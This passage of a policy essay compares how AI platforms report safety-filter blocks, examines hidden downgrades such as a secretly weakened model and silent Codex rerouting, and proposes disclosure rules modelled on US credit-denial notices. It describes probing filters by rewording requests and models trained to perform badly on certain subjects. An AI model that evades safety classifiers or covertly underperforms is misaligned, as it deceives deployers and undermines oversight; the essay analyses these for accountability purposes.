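Google returns numbers as well as labels. Its older interface, on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, gives each answer two scores for every harm category. The probability score estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful, and the severity score estimates how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter might be more certain that the first is harmful, though many people would find the second worse.

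In Google's example of a blocked answer, the `finishReason` field contains `SAFETY`, and the rating for dangerous content includes these values:

```
"blocked": true,
"probability": "HIGH",
"probabilityScore": 0.95422274,
"severity": "HARM_SEVERITY_MEDIUM",
"severityScore": 0.43398145
```

These scores let a deployer work out what a change of settings would do. Under Google's default method, the filter blocks an answer if either score reaches the threshold. Even the most permissive blocking threshold, `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, would block this answer, because its probability is high. Switching to the method that uses probability alone would give the same result. To let the answer through, the deployer would have to turn off blocking for that category. Without the scores, the deployer might try several thresholds before discovering that none of them would work.

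Google provides these ratings only while the filter is on, and the filter is `OFF` by default for recent models. A deployer that wants the ratings without the blocking needs the `BLOCK_NONE` setting, and Google restricts who can use it.

Amazon makes the same kind of test easier. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a deployer can put a guardrail into detect mode, in which it reports what it finds but takes no action. The report, called a trace, might contain:

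```
"type": "VIOLENCE",
"detected": true,
"confidence": "LOW",
"filterStrength": "HIGH",
"action": "NONE"
```

Here, the guardrail has low confidence that the text is violent. It would have blocked the text anyway, because the deployer set the filter's strength to high, and a high-strength filter acts even on low-confidence findings. AWS suggests reducing the strength to medium or low and running the test again. The pharmacy firm could run its own guardrail this way for a week and count how many real questions it would have lost. (Deployers that use both Amazon and Google need to be careful with the word "high". Amazon's `HIGH` strength blocks the most text, and Google's `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` blocks the least.)

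The trace can also include text that other platforms withhold. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* has separate optional fields for the input assessment, the output assessment, the reason for the action taken, and the model's own text (`modelOutput`). A deployer could use `modelOutput` to read a blocked answer and judge whether the guardrail was right. Google, by contrast, empties the content field when it blocks an answer.

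OpenAI has a comparable service, separate from its mandatory checks. According to OpenAI, a deployer can ask for moderation scores along with an answer and then decide what to block. If a request triggers `cyber_policy` or `invalid_prompt`, the deployer gets only the error.

### Blocks with little or no reason

Google's fixed filters return far less than its configurable ones, even within the same interface. If a fixed filter blocks a prompt, the response contains a single code:

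```
"promptFeedback": {"blockReason": "PROHIBITED_CONTENT"}
```

Google says this code usually means child sexual abuse material. A deployer that receives it may have to decide whether one of its users has committed a serious crime, with no score showing the filter's confidence and the possibility that something else triggered the block. Google has good reasons to say little to a person who sends such material, but those reasons don't apply to a deployer whose user sent it.

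Two other codes give almost no information. `BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED` means only that Google has given no reason. `OTHER` covers everything else, and Google notes in its description that the service does not support every language. A deployer with customers in many countries can't tell from `OTHER` whether a safety system blocked the prompt or the model doesn't work in that language.

Google's newer Interactions interface also appears to return less detail about configurable filters. When a filter blocks the input or the answer, the request fails with status 400 and one of four codes: `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist`. Google's example of a `safety` error has only two fields:

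```
"error": {
  "code": "safety",
  "message": "(a sentence asking the deployer to change the input)"
}
```

The example includes no harm category, probability or severity. The `safety` code covers both the input and the model's answer, so if the answer was the problem, the advice to change the input may mislead the deployer. The other three codes apply only to the input, so they show more precisely where the problem arose.

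Google still has the missing information. In AI Studio, its website for trying out models, a developer can hover over a "Content blocked" message to see the category and the probability. Pasting a blocked prompt into the website can therefore tell a developer more than the documented error does. But this works for only one prompt at a time, and an app can't use it to decide immediately what to tell its user. The two interfaces belong to different Google products, and the Interactions example may leave out fields that some real responses include. If the example is complete, though, deployers who move to the newer interface will lose the scores they need to set their thresholds.

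Microsoft's empty responses are harder to explain. Microsoft states that all its safety policies are configurable and that an error shows which category triggered the filter, but several customers have reported otherwise. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 what a company does. The request stopped with the reason `content_filter`, but the field that should have identified the filter was null. The day before, the filter for copyrighted text had briefly appeared as the cause, and LaBossiere had since set it to annotate without blocking.

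A volunteer moderator replied that a second, fixed filter layer runs beneath the one customers configure and gives no details when it blocks a request. In an earlier thread, Yoshioka (2025) had disabled the configurable filters and received a similar explanation from a contractor who moderates the forum for Microsoft.

There is better evidence that Microsoft has some fixed safeguards. In the warning that Powell posted, Microsoft states that the models may have safeguards against revealing their raw reasoning or biosecurity content. Trying to get around these safeguards breaks Microsoft's acceptable use policy, so they are not a setting that customers can change. The statement "All safety policies are configurable" is probably true only of the filters on the page where it appears.

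The fixed safeguards may not have blocked LaBossiere's question. The blocks in Powell's warning carried the code `invalid_prompt` and a message, and LaBossiere's had neither. The volunteer who blamed a fixed layer also suggested that, if the other checks failed, the empty field was likely a bug in how Microsoft reports its filters.

A similar case from the same month, April 2026, makes a fault a more plausible explanation for Mujtaba's unexplained refusals, which also involved a GPT-5 model and stopped after a move to another region. *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"* (He, 2026), written by a Microsoft employee, reports that a GPT-5.4 deployment had begun to refuse everything, including "hi", although nobody had changed the code or the instructions. Turning off the web search tool got around the problem. Six days after the first report, a moderator wrote that internal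 incident records pointed to the system that manages content-filter settings, where the severity threshold for GPT-5 models had been "set to high".

A temporary fault could explain much of that month's trouble, but not Yoshioka's case from August 2025, which involved GPT-4.1. Some of these responses may also be model refusals rather than filter blocks. Customers could not identify the cause from the responses, and even a Microsoft employee had to ask on a public forum.

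When a filter stops an agent, the platform may not report what triggered it, even if the filter worked as intended. In *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, Muru S (2026) describes using an OpenAI research model on Azure to search a company's internal files. Some tasks finished normally, but others stopped partway with the status `incomplete` and the reason `content_filter`, including one whose file contained only a few company names. Muru S asked whether the prompt, the model's reasoning or the search results had triggered the filter.

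A moderator for Microsoft answered that it could be any of them. The filter also checks the model's internal reasoning, the search queries it writes and the text its tools return. When the filter stops a task, Microsoft discards the reasoning, so "the exact trigger cannot be pinpointed after the fact". Another forum user suggested going through the output step by step to see where it breaks off, which might narrow the search but wouldn't recover the discarded reasoning. The moderator advised adding a line of context to very short files, because the filter is more likely to misjudge isolated names. That may well help, but Muru S would have to do this for every file without knowing which ones caused the block.

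### The platforms compared

If a platform has both filters that deployers configure and filters that the platform imposes, the table lists them separately. The table is based on documentation and reported cases, so an actual response may contain more than is listed here.

| Type of block | Signalled? | Category named? | Score given? | Flagged passage shown? | Rule linked? | Request ID given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
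| Anthropic, fixed classifier | Yes, as a refusal with status 200 | Usually, one of five | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, fixed checks | Yes, as an error | Yes for `cyber_policy`; only in the message for `invalid_prompt` | No | No | Sometimes, to general guidance | Yes, where available |
| Microsoft, configurable filter | Yes, as an error or a finish reason | Yes | Severity level, for four categories | Only by the groundedness filter, and only when it doesn't block | No | Yes, in the response headers |
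| Microsoft, unexplained stops | Usually, as `content_filter` | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the response headers |
| Google Agent Platform, configurable filter | Yes | Yes | Probability and severity | No | No | Not in Google's examples |
| Google Agent Platform, fixed filter | Yes | Broadly, or not at all | No | No | No | Not in Google's examples |
| Google Interactions | Yes, as an error | Broadly, by one of four codes | No | No | No | Not in Google's examples |
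| Amazon Bedrock, guardrail | Yes, with the deployer's own message | Yes | Confidence level | No, but the trace can include the model's whole answer | No | Not in the trace |

None of the platforms routinely shows the passage that triggered a block, which is what deployers most need to correct a request. Request IDs are more common. An ID doesn't give the reason for the block, but support staff can use it to find the blocked request if the deployer saved it. Microsoft's service returns the ID in the response headers, which many apps never store.

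The comparison largely supports the idea that platforms explain configurable filters more fully than imposed ones. Microsoft, Google's Agent Platform and Amazon all return a score for filters that deployers can adjust, but no imposed filter in the table returns one. Google's Agent Platform is the clearest case because the same interface returns full ratings for configurable filters and only a code for imposed ones.

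Anthropic names a category for a classifier it imposes, without returning a score. Google's Interactions interface also breaks the pattern, because it appears to give less detail about adjustable filters than about a fixed one. The fixed filter returns the fairly specific `prohibited_content`, while four adjustable categories, from harassment to dangerous content, appear to share the vague `safety`.

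The type of harm could explain the pattern just as well. Configurable filters mostly deal with insults, sexual content and violence, whereas imposed ones deal with weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse, where a platform has more reason to withhold details. Google's jailbreak filter helps separate the two explanations. It is meant to catch people trying to get past the safety systems, and a score would be unusually useful to them. Yet once a deployer turns the filter on in the Agent Platform, Google returns a severity score for a blocked prompt (0.77 in its example). This suggests that who controls the setting matters a good deal, whatever the harm. But this is only one filter, and Microsoft gives no score for its own jailbreak detection.

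A deployer can't choose a sensible threshold without seeing scores, so a configurable filter that returned none would be hard to sell. An imposed filter has no setting to adjust, so the platform loses less by returning only a bare code. But deployers have fewer ways to investigate an imposed filter. The pharmacy firm can test its own guardrail in detect mode before it affects any pharmacists. The firm has no such mode for Anthropic's biology classifier, so it has to send test questions and count the refusals, or wait for its customers to complain.

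## Blocks and downgrades the deployer is not told about

The pharmacy firm can count refusals only if it can recognise them. A platform's most basic duty is therefore to tell the deployer when a safety system has acted, even if it gives no category, score or explanation. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each fell short of this. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a safeguard designed to be invisible. In February, OpenAI moved some Codex users to an older model before most of its apps could notify them.

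### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed the hidden limits on requests about building frontier AI models. Its examples of such work were software for training models on large collections of text, systems for training across many computers, and AI chip design. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length.

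The paragraph gave three examples of how the limits could work. In prompt modification, the platform changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. Steering vectors adjust the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can change how a model behaves by training only a small number of weights. With any of these methods, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well.

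Less than an hour into a Hacker News discussion of the card, *System Card*, a commenter quoted the paragraph. The same day, Ready (2026), a software developer, published a critical post, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Willison borrowed its title for his own post.

By Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), flagged requests would switch openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and deployers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. The card's changelog records the change, but the new description of the safeguard leaves out the traffic estimate.

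The revised card describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and the original card stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Some news reports wrongly described the safeguard as a secret switch to a weaker model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would "default to a less capable model", and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting.

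This difference matters to deployers because their software can detect a switch by checking the model's name in the response. Under the original safeguard, the response could have correctly named Fable 5 and still contained a deliberately weakened answer.

### Anthropic's argument for hiding it

Anthropic had several reasons for restricting this work. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It also worried about speeding up other AI developers whose safeguards might be weaker, although it was unsure how serious that risk was. After the backlash, it added national security, citing the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips. But none of these reasons requires secrecy, because a visible refusal also restricts the work.

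Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and robust safeguards take time to build. Someone who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through, and a little rewording may be enough if the classifier covers only the clearest cases. To prevent this, the platform has to either block many similar requests, including legitimate ones by mistake, or delay the launch while it builds a better classifier.

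If the safeguard is hidden, the same person doesn't know which wording got past it. To find out, they would have to judge the quality of each answer, which could require an expensive experiment if the answer is code for training a model. Hiding a narrow classifier's decisions therefore makes it harder to get around. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguard would let it launch quickly "with very few false positives".

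This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic wanted safeguards that were visible, precise and ready by launch day, and it didn't think it could have all three. It gave up precision for biology, where it blocked almost everything, and visibility for frontier AI development. A spokesperson told Goldman that after the reversal users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, so some engineers may have had more legitimate requests blocked than before.

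But secrecy was avoidable. Anthropic made its safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) visible from the start, even though people attempting these also have good reason to probe the filters. It accepted the extra false positives.

People outside Anthropic would also have had trouble checking the claim of very few false positives. Independent testers could measure how often Fable 5 blocked biology questions because they could see each block. Customers don't know to complain about a hidden safeguard's mistakes, so the company has to find them in its own samples, and a classifier could seem precise mainly because nobody reports its errors.

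The affected traffic was concentrated, so some organisations could have had a much higher share of their requests downgraded than the overall estimate of 0.03%. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent 0.1% of all requests, Fable 5's downgrades would have affected 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, the share would be 3%. A firm that builds AI models would notice the effect on its results at either rate, though it might not know the cause.

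### What the critics objected to

Critics disagreed about the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called the secrecy a serious mistake. Giving notice resolves the complaint about secrecy but not the objections to the restriction.

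Ready's complaint was about debugging. He runs a small travel app and trained his own reranker, a model that orders search results. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about it, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, his problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. Like Patro with his genomics plan, he couldn't choose a next step without knowing the cause.

Ready's reranker was probably too ordinary to trigger the safeguard, which Anthropic meant for much larger projects. (He also misstated the estimate, which was 0.03% of traffic, not of developers.) But he could not confirm this. Anthropic had given examples of frontier development without drawing a clear line, and ordinary software companies now train and adapt models too. Even deployers who are never affected by a hidden safeguard can therefore lose time to it, because they have to consider it as a possible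 cause whenever an answer is bad.

Research results are at risk for a similar reason. A team might ask Fable 5 to write code for a new training method, receive subtly poor code and conclude that the method doesn't work. An open refusal would have delayed the team without giving them a false result.

Outside evaluators would have the same trouble. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic could explain the gap because it knew that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had fallen back to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had weakened Fable 5 invisibly, an evaluator would have seen only a lower score and probably attributed it to the model's ability.

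A weakened answer may look like a malfunction rather than a milder version of the normal answer. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress Anthropic was tracking. Still, a customer who saw failures like the prototypes' would probably have reported a software bug, and support staff who didn't know about the safeguard could have spent days looking for one.

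The secrecy also left users with no practical way to contest a mistake. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He suggested that Fable 5 might help with the medicine while "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI. Most such projects were presumably outside Anthropic's narrow target, but a medical researcher the classifier flagged by mistake would have had no refusal to show to support and no reason to ask for an exemption.

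Anthropic estimated that 99.97% of traffic was unaffected, but even users whose traffic was unaffected now had reason to suspect that a poor answer about machine learning was deliberate. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, objected in particular to Anthropic degrading research "without telling the user", according to *Behold Mythos!*. He also thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

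### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had a similar problem four months earlier, with a downgrade that left more evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability, a rating that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted by these mitigations" while the company adjusted its classifiers. It did not mention that a different model could answer their requests.

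A week later, a Codex subscriber noticed that the service had become much slower during the afternoon and that its answers felt different. The subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that they turned on detailed logs and found the model listed in the response as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. They wrote that the problem later returned, even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

OpenAI confirmed the rerouting in its documentation and expected it to affect a very small portion of requests. Only the latest alpha (early test) version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice, but OpenAI promised the same notice in all its Codex apps "in the next few days". A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes another statement, in which OpenAI said it planned to include a link to its trusted access programme for people who needed the stronger model.

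OpenAI also planned to check individual requests, rather than whole accounts, in most cases, which would make a notice much easier to act on. When a platform downgrades an account, the request that gets the weaker answer may be unrelated to the one that caused the flag, so rewriting the latest prompt probably won't help the developer.

It isn't clear how many of the affected users OpenAI had meant to reroute. In a Hacker News thread by usefulposter, one commenter said a bug had flagged the wrong people, but cited only OpenAI's post of 5 February, which doesn't mention a bug. Another commenter objected to paying for the stronger model and getting the weaker one.

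The model name in the logs is also not fully reliable. GitClear's *Codex* reproduces release notes in which OpenAI reports fixing false signs of a safety downgrade. The Codex tool had been reading the model name from the response body, and OpenAI changed it to read the response header instead. The subscriber's log entry also came from the body, so it doesn't prove a switch on its own, but the slower service and OpenAI's account of the rerouting make one likely.

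Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by the end of April, users could see the switch in a notice as well as in the logs. He collected complaints from people whose work had no obvious connection to hacking, including one tidying up user interface code and another preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. People working with OpenAI on Codex thanked users for such reports, which would help them tune the classifier. Vaughan also warned companies with compliance requirements that a session might run on a different model from the one they had configured, and said their audit records should allow for this.

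OpenAI applies different safeguards to its API. When OpenAI revoked API deployers' access to GPT-5.3-Codex, they got an error, so they at least knew something had happened. The missing notices mainly affected people who used OpenAI's own coding product.

### Whether market pressure is enough

Both companies changed course quickly, which is the best argument against a legal duty to give notice. Anthropic reversed its policy about a day after launch, under pressure from customers, researchers and the press. OpenAI promised notices within days. A law would have taken far longer, and its definitions might have been out of date before it took effect. Platforms also compete for developers, who can often switch models without rebuilding their product, so a reputation for secretly weakening answers loses them customers.

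However, the critics of Fable 5 knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it. The Hacker News commenter was quoting the system card and hadn't detected a suspicious answer. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, some affected customers might have noticed poor results, but they would have struggled to trace them to a policy. Another company might conclude from the anger that it should keep its answers honest, or that it should disclose less in its system card.

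The Codex episode is better evidence for market pressure, because the subscriber noticed the switch without a clear announcement. But that was possible only because OpenAI's response included the name of the model that had answered. Fable 5's original safeguard would have left no such clue. Customers can punish a downgrade once the platform publicly admits it or the response contains a trace of it, but they can't count on competition to make platforms provide either.

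The people affected were also unusually well placed to complain, because they were programmers and AI researchers, many of whom can read logs, compare models and reach a large audience online. A pharmacist who receives a vague answer about an antidote has none of these advantages and may not know which company's model wrote it. If her hospital complained to the pharmacy firm, the firm would probably first look for a fault in its own software.

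Two quick corrections also can't show how often market pressure fails, because nobody can count the downgrades that stayed secret. Sales figures are unlikely to settle the question for Fable 5. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a US export-control directive ended access to the model on 12 June, so customers had only three days to leave over the hidden safeguard. On this evidence, market pressure works well once a downgrade is known but doesn't ensure that it becomes known, so a legal duty could be limited to disclosure.

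### What a minimum rule would cover

A rule against silent downgrades could be short:

> If a platform weakens an answer or switches to another model because its safety or policy systems flagged the request or the account, it must tell the deployer in a machine-readable field of that response.

This would cover the Codex rerouting, all three methods in Fable 5's original card, and a platform that quietly removed an agent's tools or reduced a model's reasoning time. If the platform downgraded a whole account, every weaker response would need the mark. A general warning in a system card would not be enough, because Anthropic disclosed in its card that Fable 5 would weaken some answers but did not tell anyone which ones.

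A single true-or-false value would satisfy the rule, without a reason, a score or the passage that triggered the classifier. An attacker could still use that value for probing, so platforms may have to block more legitimate requests, which is the drawback Anthropic described. The rule still seems worthwhile, because a deployer can work around a visible block but may build on a secretly weakened answer for weeks.

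Limits that a company introduces in training are harder to report because no system makes a decision about a particular request. Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in this way. The company could disclose the limit in the model's documentation, but it would have nothing to mark in the response. If a company trained a model to perform badly only when it recognised certain subjects, the effect on the deployer would be much the same as that of a hidden classifier, but there would be no separate classifier to report the event. At a minimum, the company should name those subjects in the documentation.

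A platform might also downgrade answers to save money or cope with heavy demand. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool in ways that made it worse. If the rule applied only to safety measures, a platform could describe a safety downgrade as a way of managing capacity, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. A simpler rule would require every response to name the model or models that wrote it, whatever the reason for the choice. That rule would still not cover changes to a model's settings or hidden instructions, for which the platform's motive would matter.

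Many platforms add safety instructions to every request. Marking every response would make the mark useless, so the rule should apply only when a platform treats a request or account differently because of a flag.

A platform may want to avoid alerting a suspect, for example while it investigates a group of hackers. In most cases it can refuse the request with a general message that doesn't mention the investigation, which the rule would allow. If investigators need the suspect to keep using the service without noticing anything, the law could allow a short exemption and require the platform to record each use of it. Without a time limit, a platform could use the exemption to hide any downgrade it found awkward to explain.

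The notice also has to reach the deployer. In some Claude interfaces, Anthropic switches models automatically and the deployer can't turn this off. The switch is reported as a separate event in the session, so software that reads only the answers would miss it. A reseller could cause the same problem by removing the notice before passing on the response, so the rule would have to apply to resellers too.

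Enforcement would be difficult when a downgrade leaves the model's name unchanged. A regulator could test a service from outside, but it would have trouble telling a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. It would need access to the platform's internal records, or an employee willing to report the downgrade. A clear legal duty would at least give that employee a specific breach to report.

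## Credit-denial notices as a model

A ban on silent downgrades would only require platforms to signal that something had happened. Since March 1977, US lenders have owed rejected applicants specific reasons as well as notice, even when a computer makes the decision by comparing a score with a cut-off. A safety classifier works in much the same way, so the lending rules are an obvious model for platforms.

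The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* contains the basic duty, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds the details in Regulation B and an official commentary on it. Lenders call the resulting letter an adverse action notice.

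### What triggers a notice

The CFPB's definition of adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an account and worsening its terms. A change that affects nearly all accounts of the same kind doesn't count, so a lender that raises everyone's interest rate doesn't have to give a reason.

A lender may also offer less than the applicant asked for. If she accepts this counteroffer, there is no adverse action. A fallback to a weaker model is similar. But the lender has to tell the applicant about the counteroffer, and she can turn it down, while a customer who isn't told about a downgrade can't.

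Card issuers don't have to send a notice for most declined payments. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives examples, including an expired card, a purchase over the limit, a broken authorisation system and a burst of spending that suggests fraud. Issuers usually do have to send a notice when they close a cardholder's account.

This exemption makes credit law hard to apply to safety blocks. Each request a deployer sends uses its existing account with the platform, as a card payment uses an existing credit account. Under a literal reading of the credit rules, the platform would owe the pharmacy firm a reason for closing its account, but not for blocking a single question. The analogy is therefore a much stronger argument for explaining suspensions than for explaining individual blocks.

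Lenders owe no notice when they close an account because the customer is behind on payments. A platform might argue that it also owes no notice to a customer who broke its usage policy. The comparison is weak, because both sides can check whether a payment arrived, but the customer may dispute that it broke the policy.

### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A written notice of adverse action must name the lender and the agency that supervises it, describe the action and summarise the ban on discrimination. It must also either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If it doesn't give the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has another 30 to reply. If both use all their time, it can lawfully take 120 days for the applicant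 to learn why the lender turned her down.

A lender must give specific reasons for denying credit, and they must be the principal ones. It can't simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Even if true, those statements give her nothing to check or change.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several rules about which reasons count:

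- The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal one.
- It must give the real factor even if the connection with credit risk is obscure. The example is "age of automobile".
- It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If one fact triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact.
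- If the lender uses a score and then a human review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

Several of these rules would suit safety filters well. Encoded strings can trigger Anthropic's weapons filters, though they have no more obvious connection with weapons than an old car has with an unpaid loan. A platform under the credit rules would still have to name them. Most of what platforms now return would probably fail the test.

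| What the customer receives | Would it pass as a specific reason? |
|---|---|
| "appears to violate our Usage Policy" (Anthropic's coding tool) | No, because it cites an internal policy |
| `OTHER` (Google) | No, because it identifies no factor |
| A list of layers that might have refused the request (AWS) | No, because the reason must come from the layer that acted |
| `bio` (Anthropic) | Probably not |
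| "Sexual (medium)" (Microsoft) | Probably not |
| A link to the public code that the answer matched (Microsoft) | Probably |

The category codes are the hardest to judge. A lender may give a reason about as brief as `bio`, such as "length of residence", but that is a fact used to calculate the applicant's score, while `bio` is the kind of harm the classifier predicts. A credit score predicts the risk that the borrower won't repay, and a notice that said only "credit risk" would clearly fail. To meet the same standard, a platform would have to identify what in the request made the classifier predict biological harm.

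### Deriving the reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons for a failing score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

Suppose a hypothetical lender requires 200 points and an applicant scores 161.

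| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Payment history | 40 | 52 | 12 | 66 | 26 |
| Length of employment | 22 | 32 | 10 | 33 | 11 |
| Length of residence | 14 | 22 | 8 | 23 | 9 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 30 | 5 | 37 | 12 |
| Savings | 30 | 24 | None | 26 | None |
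| Total | 161 | 205 | 44 | 233 | 72 |

(The totals in the shortfall columns are net of her above-average points for savings.)

If the lender compares her with applicants who barely passed, the four reasons are debt relative to income, payment history, length of employment and length of residence, in that order. If it compares her with all applicants, payment history comes first and recent applications for credit replace length of residence. The lender may lawfully give her either list, or use another method that produces substantially similar results.

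Neither list shows her how to get the loan. She needs 39 more points. If she reduced her debt to the average for applicants who barely passed, she would gain only 15 and fail again. She would have to match their averages on all four factors in the first list to reach 206. She can't work this out from the notice because the lender doesn't have to disclose the points, the averages or the pass mark.

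### Outside data and intermediaries

Payment history usually comes from a credit report, in which case a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), also applies. It covers anyone who takes adverse action because of such a report, not only lenders. Under section 1681m of the U.S. Code, the lender's notice must give the applicant any credit score the lender used, the main factors behind the score, and the name of the agency that supplied the report. It must also state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. She has 60 days to get a free copy of the report, and she can dispute anything in it that is wrong or incomplete.

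A lender can't satisfy ECOA by listing the factors behind an applicant's credit score, because it may have denied her for another reason. She may therefore be entitled to separate explanations of the score and the decision. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider, though she can get the credit reporting agency to correct a missed payment that wasn't hers and then apply again. Credit law is therefore a model for how platforms handle notice, reasons and records, but not appeals.

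ECOA also covers applications that reach a lender through someone else, such as a broker. The lender can send its notice through the broker if the notice identifies the lender. If several lenders have turned the applicant down, one notice can cover them all, but it must match any reasons to the right lender. A lender isn't liable if the broker fails to pass the notice on correctly, as long as the lender gave the broker accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent mistakes.

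This division of work would suit AI platforms better than almost anything else in the credit rules. The platform knows why it blocked the request, so it would have to return an accurate reason promptly. The pharmacy firm, which knows the pharmacist, would then have to turn that reason into a message she can use. A reseller would also have to pass the reason on and identify whose filter blocked the request.

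One exception in the credit rules would not suit AI platforms. If an applicant accepts a loan from one lender, the others that refused her don't have to notify her. This makes sense for loans because a dollar is worth the same from any bank. Under the same exception, a deployer that tries three models and gets an answer from the last would not be told about the two refusals. But an answer from a weaker model may be worse, so the deployer still needs to know that the stronger ones refused.

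### Business applicants and records

A deployer is a business, so the closest parallel is the rule for business credit. A business with revenue of $1 million or less in the previous year gets the same treatment as a consumer, except that the lender can give its decision orally and can explain the right to reasons when the business applies. The lender must tell a larger business its decision "within a reasonable time", and 30 days always counts as reasonable. It must give that business written reasons only if the business asks in writing within 60 days.

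The lighter rule also covers trade credit, whatever the size of the business. A supplier gives trade credit when it lets a customer pay later for equipment or supplies, so this is the kind of credit in Regulation B most like a platform's relationship with a deployer. A platform that copied this rule would tell deployers about each block and explain it on request.

Explaining only on request saves a lender from writing unwanted letters, but it saves a platform very little work, because the platform can put a reason code in the response it already sends. The size threshold also works badly for deployers. A large deployer may be better at asking for reasons, but it also has more end users waiting for an explanation, and it can't write to the platform about each of them.

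The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep records for 25 months after notifying a consumer, and generally for 12 months after notifying a business. For larger businesses and trade credit, the minimum is 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks for reasons or asks the lender to keep the records. An official investigation extends these periods until the case ends.

The lender must keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it, the notice, the reasons and any written complaint that the lender broke the law. If a computer made the decision from the data entered into it, keeping those data is enough.

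The 60-day minimum matches the 60 days that a larger business gets to ask for reasons, so the records should still exist when it asks. A platform that deletes its records after 30 days couldn't offer the same 60 days. But keeping the data the computer read is a much bigger step for a platform than for a lender, whose data may be a few dozen figures. A safety classifier reads the whole request, including any patient details the pharmacist typed in.

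### The position after the CFPB withdrew its circulars

The CFPB published two circulars about how these rules apply to complex models, and later withdrew both. Circular 2022-03 warned lenders that they still had to give reasons even if they considered a model too complicated, opaque or new to explain. A credit union association official quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) saw no new interpretation of Regulation B in the circular.

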